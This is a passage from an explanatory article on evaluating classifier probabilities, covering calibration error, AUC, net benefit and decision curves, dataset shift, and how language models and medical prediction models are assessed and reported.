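Guo and colleagues found that calibration got worse with more layers, wider layers and less weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). They attribute this to training networks to minimize log loss. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the loss further only by becoming more confident, and some of that confidence is misplaced on new images. In one training run, log loss on the test images rose during the later stages while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%, which means the network's probability estimates got worse even as it chose the correct class more often.

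*Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap between training data and new data in a small network. When the network was trained with a method called Muon, its calibration error fell almost to zero on the training images but stayed high on test images.

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Some of the newest families, including Vision Transformers, were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks Guo and colleagues had studied, although many researchers had concluded that larger and more accurate networks would be worse calibrated. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images but better calibrated on distorted or unusual ones. The amount of data used for initial training made little difference.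 For one network, the binned ECE after temperature scaling was between 0.018 and 0.019 whether that training used 1.3 million or 300 million images. Minderer and colleagues suspect that the design of the network matters more.

### When to stop training

Developers often stop training when the loss on held-out data is lowest. This loss is the sum of calibration error and refinement error, and *Rethinking Early Stopping* reports that the two reach their lowest values at different points of training. Suppose a network has these errors after 20 and 40 passes through its training data:

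| | 20 passes | 40 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement error | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Calibration error | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Total loss | 0.31 | 0.34 |

The usual rule would stop at 20 passes. But recalibration can remove most of the calibration error, so the network trained for 40 passes could reach a loss close to 0.26. The article therefore recommends stopping when the refinement error is lowest and then recalibrating. It also proves, for a simplified form of logistic regression, that calibration error and refinement error are lowest at different strengths of the penalty on large coefficients. The same argument applies to choosing any other setting.

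### Language models before and after post-training

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, found that large language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. For open questions, the researchers had the model propose an answer and then give the probability, P(True), that the answer was true. They also trained models to estimate, before answering, the probability that their answer would be correct. These estimates partly generalized to new kinds of task but were less well calibrated there.

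Developers first train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to act as an assistant. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, among others, for the finding that base models are less accurate but better calibrated than post-trained ones. A likely reason is that base models learn by minimizing log loss, a proper score, on the next token, while post-training rewards answers that people or graders prefer, whether or not the model's probabilities are accurate.

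Kong and colleagues use the base model to correct the post-trained one without labels. Suppose the post-trained model gives half the cases 10% and the other half 70%, while a calibrated base model gives all of them 50%. The post-trained model's average is only 40%, so its probabilities must be too low overall. On three families of small language models, the method reduced binned ECE by more than 40% on common benchmarks.

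### Results from 2026

Madrid-García and colleagues report both measures for several models released in 2026. GPT-6 Sol wrote out a probability for each option, while the other models in the table returned probabilities directly, without generating text. The models answered the examination in English and Spanish, and chose the most likely diagnosis in 52 harder cases with 5 to 18 options each. The examination results are for the English version.

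| Model | Exam: accuracy | Exam: binned ECE | Exam: AUC | Cases: accuracy | Cases: binned ECE | Cases: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.4% | 0.014 | too few errors | 76.9% | 0.074 | 0.87 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.7% | 0.062 | too few errors | 63.5% | 0.113 | 0.88 |
| Clef | 93.0% | 0.034 | 0.79 | 59.6% | 0.066 | 0.80 |
| Jev | 91.9% | 0.010 | 0.92 | 50.0% | 0.174 | 0.74 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 86.0% | 0.073 | 0.93 | 40.4% | 0.331 | 0.81 |

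Jev was almost perfectly calibrated on the examination but overconfident on the cases, so good calibration on one task is weak evidence of good calibration on another, even within one medical specialty. Microsoft-Decision-1's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well on the cases, although it averaged 73% and the model's accuracy was 40%. With 52 cases, a perfectly calibrated model could have a binned ECE of about 0.1 by chance, so the results for GPT-6 Sol and Clef are not evidence of miscalibration. The AUCs are also imprecise, and the interval for GPT-6 Sol runs from 0.75 to 0.96.

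Khaitan and colleagues studied a much harder task. In August 2026 ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and stated a probability for each. It then tried to prove or disprove them. After the researchers excluded conjectures that were unclear or already settled, 87 remained:

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average probability | Share settled |
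|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.59 | 42 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 to 0.69 | 19 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 to 0.79 | 17 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| 0.80 to 0.89 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |

The model settled nine open research problems, but its probabilities implied that it would settle about 54. The binned ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351, while constantly predicting the actual success rate would have given a Brier score of 0.093. The AUC was 0.71, so the probabilities were somewhat useful for deciding which problems to try first. But with only nine successes, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives an interval of about 0.52 to 0.91 for the AUC, and the true uncertainty is larger because some of the conjectures had linked solutions. The success rate also depends on how long the model kept trying, since there was no fixed limit on computation.

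On more ordinary questions, the best source of confidence varies from model to model. *Confidence Comes from Experience* compares stated percentages with agreement among ten samples:

| Model | Stated: AUC | Stated: binned ECE | Agreement: AUC | Agreement: binned ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.785 | 0.117 | 0.810 | 0.075 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.809 | 0.076 | 0.734 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.814 | 0.087 | 0.786 | 0.092 |
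| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.851 | 0.025 | 0.749 | 0.090 |

Agreement did better on both measures for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and stated confidence did better for the other three models. By contrast, *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) favors agreement. Stated confidence and agreement had nearly the same binned ECE, 0.036 and 0.043, but agreement had more than twice the discrimination term in Murphy's decomposition. A researcher who looked only at calibration error would have seen no reason to prefer either. The pooled figures for the two sources of confidence come from somewhat different questions, which may explain part of the difference.

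*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) warns that models often report 90% to 100% confidence but are right far less often. Its figures for Claude Fable 5 are more favourable, at least in the version of the test without buried evidence. The model gave 97 of its 123 answers a confidence of at least 90%, with an average of 94.5%, and 94.8% of those 97 were correct. Calculated from the article's four confidence groups, the model's binned ECE is about 0.05 and its AUC about 0.72. GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers in the top group, so its confidence gives little basis for telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

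Smaller models did worse on mathematics in *When Words Fall Short* (2026). Claude Haiku 4.5 had an AUC of 0.58 and a binned ECE of 0.30, and GPT-5 mini had 0.64 and 0.18. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an AUC of 0.69, and its Brier score (0.137) was almost identical to its binned ECE (0.136). This happens when a model is nearly always certain, because both measures equal the error rate if every answer is given 100% confidence.

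Some benchmarks report no AUC. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions three times and ranked them by Brier score. They describe Claude Opus 4.6 as the best calibrated, but a Brier score also reflects accuracy and discrimination. The Brier skill score, with each model's accuracy as the base rate, separates two models that tied:

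| | Accuracy | Brier score | Binned ECE | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.766 | 0.117 | 0.067 | 0.35 |
| One human volunteer | 0.705 | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.367 | 0.344 | −0.48 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro matched Opus's Brier score by answering more questions correctly, but Opus's confidence was a better indicator of which of its answers were right. The volunteer was the least accurate of the top four, but their confidence was the best indicator of which answers were right.

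### The "hallucination rate" in AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis, asks 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, because giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one. The hallucination rate is

incorrect answers / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of a partial answer or none, when it fails to answer a question correctly. It reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October.

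The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or skipped, but it is easily mistaken for the share of answers that are wrong. A model that answers all 100 questions and gets 90 right has a hallucination rate of 100%, because it skipped none of the ten it didn't get right. One that gets 10 right, gets 30 wrong and skips 60 has a rate of only 33%, although three quarters of its answers are wrong.

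Jackson and colleagues describe models with low hallucination rates as better calibrated, but the test collects no probabilities to compare with how often answers are correct. The first of these two models would have a hallucination rate of 100% whether it gave every answer a confidence of 90%, which would make it perfectly calibrated, or 100%, which would make it overconfident.

The rate does not measure discrimination either, because it depends on how confident a model must be before it answers. Suppose a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the questions, and its confidence always equals that chance. It is then perfectly calibrated and has an AUC of 5/6. If it answers whenever its confidence exceeds *t*, and no answers are partially correct, its hallucination rate is

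(1 − *t*)² / (1 + *t*²).

With a threshold of 0.21, the rate is about 59% and the model answers 48% of all questions correctly. With a threshold of 0.75, the rate is 4% and the model answers 22% correctly. A single model could therefore produce both published figures without any change in its calibration or discrimination. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon may well differ in calibration or discrimination too, but finding out would require their confidence on each question, including those they declined to answer.

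## What the two measures leave out

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated and rank cases fairly well, yet not change any decisions. The two-value classifier discussed earlier predicts 0.25 for half the cases and 0.75 for the other half. Both predictions match the observed frequencies, and its AUC is 0.75. But a doctor who treats every patient with a probability of at least 0.1 would treat everyone, just as they could without the classifier. AUC and calibration error don't measure this because neither depends on the decision threshold, and the right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

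Van Calster and colleagues argue that good discrimination and calibration don't establish that a model can guide treatment, though people often infer this. Acting on a moderately calibrated model is never worse on average than treating everyone or no one, but it may be no better, and collecting the model's inputs can cost money or harm patients. Real models are also somewhat miscalibrated, and the size of the calibration error doesn't show whether it affects decisions at the threshold people use.

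### Net benefit

Net benefit weighs the correct and incorrect yes predictions at a given threshold, and the weight comes from the threshold itself. With losses of *A* for a false positive and *B* for a missed event, the best threshold *t* is again *A*/(*A* + *B*), so

*A*/*B* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

At ADNEX's threshold of 10%, this ratio is 1/9. Net benefit counts each true positive as 1 and subtracts each false positive at this rate:

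net benefit = true positives/*n* − (false positives/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Treating no one has a net benefit of 0, and the highest possible value is the base rate. The formula's weights account for patients classified as negative, even though it has no separate term for them. The weights measure the harm of a false positive against leaving a healthy person untreated, and the benefit of a true positive against missing the disease.

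At a threshold of 10%, the results for the 894 women in the ADNEX study are:

| Strategy | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow ADNEX | 414 | 164 | 0.44 |
| Advanced surgery for everyone | 434 | 460 | 0.43 |
| Advanced surgery for no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Compared with giving every woman advanced surgery, following ADNEX spares 296 women with benign tumours that surgery but misses 20 cancers. If finding one cancer counts as much as avoiding nine unnecessary advanced operations, sparing the 296 women is equivalent to finding about 33 cancers. Subtracting the 20 missed cancers leaves a net gain equivalent to finding about 13, or 0.014 per woman. This is the same as avoiding 13 unnecessary advanced operations per 100 women without missing any more cancers.

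The gain is small even though the model has an AUC of 0.91, because almost half the women had cancer and, at a 10% threshold, advanced surgery for everyone is already a good policy. The net benefit of that policy falls to 0.14 at a 40% threshold, because false positives count for more.

The gain of 0.014 has a standard error of about 0.005, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Van Calster and colleagues recommend confidence intervals for other measures but not for net benefit, where researchers disagree about whether intervals are useful.

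Since people disagree about the threshold, Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed in 2006 plotting net benefit over a range of thresholds, which gives a decision curve. ADNEX's curve was above the curves for treating everyone and treating no one at every threshold from 5% to 40%, the range clinicians had considered reasonable.

### When miscalibration makes a classifier harmful

The ten cases show how miscalibration can make a classifier worse than having none:

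| Threshold | Original predictions | Halved predictions | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.350 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.314 | 0.257 | 0.286 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.100 | 0 | −1.500 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.2, the original predictions lead to treatment for everyone. The halved predictions exclude the four cases now at 0.1, one of which is an event. This avoids three false positives, weighted 0.25 each, but misses an event, weighted 1. Someone who followed the halved predictions would do worse than someone who ignored them and treated everyone, even though both sets of predictions have an AUC of 0.74.

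The original predictions have a calibration error of 0.08, which is harmless at a threshold of 0.2 but harmful at 0.8. At 0.8, they lead to treatment for the four cases predicted at 0.9, but only 75% of these are events, which is too few to justify treatment.

*Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning* compares the existing Framingham risk model with several new ones, using data from the Norwegian HUNT health study. The Framingham model discriminated about as well as the new models but overestimated risk. Its net benefit was consistently lower, and was negative at higher thresholds. After a simple recalibration that left discrimination unchanged, its decision curve was close to that of the best new model.

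### What net benefit does not show

Even if net benefit measures what users care about, a low value doesn't show what is wrong with a classifier. At a threshold of 0.3, the halved predictions have a net benefit of 0.257, and recalibration would raise it to 0.314. A classifier with the same net benefit but poor discrimination would need better inputs or a different model. Van Calster and colleagues therefore keep calibration and discrimination as guides to improving a model. They add that miscalibration is often a sign that researchers need to understand the new setting better.

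A related measure, expected cost, can help separate the two problems. It uses the best threshold for the given costs, so it depends only on the ranking. With a cost of 9 for a missed cancer and 1 for an unnecessary operation, ADNEX's average cost per woman is 0.38 at a threshold of 10%, but Van Calster and colleagues found a minimum of 0.35 at 6%. The lower threshold works better because ADNEX's predictions are too low, so choosing it has much the same effect as recalibrating the model.

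Decision curves also make it hard to rank many classifiers, because the curves may cross. The Brier score combines all thresholds in one number, but Assel and colleagues objected in 2017 that it includes thresholds no clinician would use. In response, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) proposed a version of the Brier score that averages the loss over only a plausible range of thresholds, in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. For the ten cases and thresholds from 0.05 to 0.4, the average height of the Murphy curve is 0.202 for the original predictions, 0.225 for treating everyone and 0.255 for the halved predictions. By this measure, too, the halved predictions are worse than treating everyone without a classifier.

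Net benefit assumes that treating one patient doesn't prevent treating another. If a hospital has 20 free intensive-care beds, doctors may want to give them to the 20 patients at highest risk, and recalibration that keeps patients in the same order won't change who those 20 are. Flores and colleagues suggest measuring precision among that many top-ranked cases when the number of places is known, and using AUC when it is uncertain. But they argue that most decisions are independent and have uncertain thresholds, which favours proper scores.

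None of these measures shows what happens when doctors start to act on a model. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) found that a model can harm patients through self-fulfilling prophecies and still have good discrimination or calibration after a hospital adopts it. Suppose doctors treat two equally large groups of patients, and 20% of the first group die and 50% of the second. A model predicts these risks correctly, and doctors stop treating the second group because its outlook seems poor. If 80% of that group now die, the model's AUC rises from 0.66 to 0.80. Recalibrating the model on the new outcomes would restore its calibration. To detect the harm, researchers need to compare patients' outcomes with and without the model, for example in a randomized trial.

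### When the population changes

A classifier may perform differently from one hospital to another. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) explains that AUC and calibration respond differently to a change of population. AUC depends on how the predictions are distributed among cases with the event and among cases without it, while calibration depends on how often the event happens among cases with a given prediction.

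Take a diagnosis based on symptoms. If a disease becomes more common but causes the same symptoms, the predictions for ill people have the same distribution as before, and so do those for healthy people. The AUC therefore doesn't change. But a larger share of the people with any given symptoms are now ill, so the old probabilities are too low. As with balanced training data, the odds change by the same factor for everyone:

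new odds = old odds × (new odds of the base rate / old odds of the base rate).

If the base rate rises from 0.2 to 0.5, its odds rise from 1/4 to 1, so a prediction of 0.2 should now be 0.5. Adding a constant to every prediction's log-odds corrects the predictions. *TAFFY* (2026), which presents a foundation model for tables, gives the general correction for any number of classes, which multiplies each class's probability by a weight for that class and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

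In prognosis, the predictors often contribute to the outcome instead of resulting from it, as age and cholesterol contribute to a later heart attack. A specialist clinic may see older patients than a family doctor does, while a person of a given age and cholesterol level has the same risk in both places. A model that predicts each person's risk correctly therefore stays calibrated, but its AUC changes if risk varies more or less among the clinic's patients than among the family doctor's.

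In a simulation, van Amsterdam set up one prognostic model and one diagnostic model in three settings. The table gives values calculated from those settings for the AUC of a correct prognostic model, the AUC of a diagnostic model, and the true probability for patients whose predicted probability is 0.2 under a diagnostic model from the screening setting.

| Setting | Prognosis: base rate | Prognosis: AUC | Diagnosis: base rate | Diagnosis: AUC | Diagnosis: true probability at 0.2 |
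|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| General practice | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Hospital | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

The prognostic model has a lower AUC in the hospital than in general practice, even though the base rate is the same, because the hospital patients' risks are closer together. Retraining the model would not help, since every predicted risk is already correct.

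The proof that calibration survives a new mix of patients requires strong calibration, meaning that every prediction equals the true probability for that patient's inputs. A classifier that is only moderately calibrated can become miscalibrated when the mix changes. In the two-group case, a classifier predicts 0.5 for everyone, but the true probability is 0.3 in one group and 0.7 in the other. It is moderately calibrated when the groups are the same size. If the low-risk group grows to 80% of the population, only 38% of cases are events, so the predictions are too high on average, although nobody's risk has changed.

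To test the theory on real models, van Amsterdam selected 1,170 external validations of 342 models from a larger review of cardiovascular prediction models. The variance of the relative change in AUC from the original study to the validation was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts. But only 16 of the validations tested diagnostic models, and the review had no usable data on calibration. Many diagnostic models also include causes of disease, such as age, so real models rarely fit either category exactly.

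Van Amsterdam concludes that stability in one measure across hospitals is better evidence of robustness when the other measure changes than when both stay stable. When both are stable, the hospitals may simply have had similar patients. This is a useful warning, but the article goes too far in saying that stability in both measures proves the settings were similar. Two changes in the mix of risks can cancel out and leave the AUC the same, as one of the article's footnotes describes.

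Net benefit depends on the population too. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX flags 95% of malignant tumours and 36% of benign ones. If these rates stayed the same in a hospital where only 10% of tumours were malignant, the model's net benefit would be 0.06, compared with 0 for treating everyone. This advantage would be four times as large as in the study, so a decision curve from one hospital can't show how useful a model will be in another.

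### Benchmarks with shifted data

Researchers have recently built benchmarks in which the test data differ from the training data in realistic ways. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena, the largest such benchmark for tables, which tests 11 models on 142 data sets chosen from 1,128. The researchers split each data set to match its intended use. To detect fraud in future transactions, for example, they would train on earlier transactions and test on later ones. For a model meant for new hospitals, they would put all of each hospital's patients in either the training data or the test data.

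For two data sets with groups of related cases, using random splits instead of grouped ones changed the models' ranking considerably, with rank correlations of only 0.49 and 0.60 between the two versions. Foundation models did well on data sets with up to 100,000 training rows, but tuned conventional models beat them on larger data sets and on those with grouped splits. Splits by time made no significant difference to the foundation models' rank after the researchers accounted for data set size.

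BeyondArena measures two-class tasks by AUC, which can't detect the miscalibration that a new base rate causes. It measures tasks with more classes by log loss, and recalibration improved that score for nine of the 11 models. The exceptions were TabPFN-2.6 and RealMLP. The researchers now recommend recalibrating the other models by default.

*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a shift more directly, by comparing the AUC on test data from the training population with the AUC on data from a different one. The data sets covered home-equity loans with a different repayment rate, blood lead in children from households at a different poverty level, and voter turnout in the southern United States. Across nine foundation models, the AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060, with the largest drops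 for blood lead.

Loza and colleagues conclude that every model got worse, although they mention small improvements for some. For the loans, the test set from the original population had only 278 cases, so an AUC near 0.72 has a standard error of at least 0.03, and a small drop could be chance. A new repayment rate alone wouldn't lower the AUC, so any real drop means something else about the borrowers changed. A narrower mix of cases can lower the AUC even if the predictions are no worse. The study didn't measure calibration, so its results don't show whether the probabilities remained usable.

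*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) compares five calibration methods used during training and ten used afterwards, on naturally occurring dataset shifts.

A change in the inputs doesn't always make predictions worse. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes four data sets, including hospital readmissions and credit defaults, where five standard detectors easily detected a change in the inputs, but accuracy had not dropped enough to count as harmful. By that standard, an alarm based on the inputs alone would have been false. But accuracy depends only on which class the model predicts, so the probabilities may still have become less reliable.

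### Recommended and actual reporting

Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures against two criteria. A measure should be proper and have a clear purpose, either describing the predictions statistically or evaluating decisions in a way that accounts for the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures met both criteria, 14 met one, and the F1 score met neither.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and is often used for rare events. It ignores true negatives, so its value depends on which class the analyst calls the event. For the ten cases at a threshold of 0.5, F1 is 0.73. If the analyst swaps the two class labels, it falls to 0.67, although the underlying predictions and outcomes are the same.

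All measures based on yes-or-no predictions, including accuracy, are improper at most of the thresholds clinicians would use. When the researchers recalibrated ADNEX, accuracy and most of the other summary measures of this kind got worse, while every strictly proper measure improved.

They recommend four reports as essential, and the published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), keeps the same list:

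- the AUC
- a calibration plot
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve
- a plot of the predicted probabilities for events and non-events separately.

The last plot can show details that the AUC hides. For ADNEX, most benign tumours had very low predictions, while predictions for malignant tumours were more spread out. The list leaves out the Brier score and log loss because they mix discrimination with calibration, though Van Calster and colleagues consider them useful for choosing between models on the same data. The advice is for medicine, and the decision curve would be harder to use in a field with no agreed range of thresholds.

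Published studies often fall short of this list. In 2019 Van Calster and colleagues noted that, according to systematic reviews, studies assessed calibration far less often than discrimination. Recent reviews suggest that this is still true. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* covers models for intensive-care patients with sepsis, and *Artificial intelligence for venous thromboembolism risk stratification in surgical patients* (Shah, Gadelrab and colleagues, 2026) covers blood clots after surgery. The remaining entries in the table are *Identification of undiagnosed valvular heart disease in the community* and *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Models for the Detection and Prediction of Sarcopenia* (a loss of muscle).

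| Subject of review | Number reviewed | Reported calibration | Reported clinical utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 75 studies | 38 (51%) | 37 (49%) |
| Blood clots | 34 studies | 12 (35%) | – |
| Heart valve disease | 33 models | 11 (33%) | 1 (3%) |
| Sarcopenia | 28 studies | 10 (36%) | 6 (21%) |

By comparison, 64 of the 75 sepsis studies (85%) reported an AUC, as did all the studies of heart valve disease and blood clots. The figure for blood clots is 100% only because Shah and colleagues excluded studies that didn't report one. The reviews cover different diseases and periods, so the higher figure for sepsis doesn't show that reporting is improving. Only three of the sepsis studies tested a model prospectively, on patients followed forward in time.

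Even these counts may be too high, because the only calibration method that Shah and colleagues list for one blood-clot study is the Brier score, which can't separate calibration from discrimination. Calibration is especially important for these models because the base rates differ so much. Clots occurred in 0.3% of patients in a study of neck surgery and 21.4% in a study of injured patients. A model from one of these hospitals could have the same AUC at the other and still give probabilities that are wrong by a large factor.

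Machine-learning researchers report the recommended measures even less often. Flores and colleagues used a language model to identify the measures in 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. At the two conferences that don't specialize in health, more than half of the papers that evaluated two-class classifiers used accuracy, and AUC was the second most common measure. At the health conference, AUC was the most common. The Brier score appeared in less than 15% of papers and log loss in less than 5%, although developers routinely train classifiers to minimize log loss.
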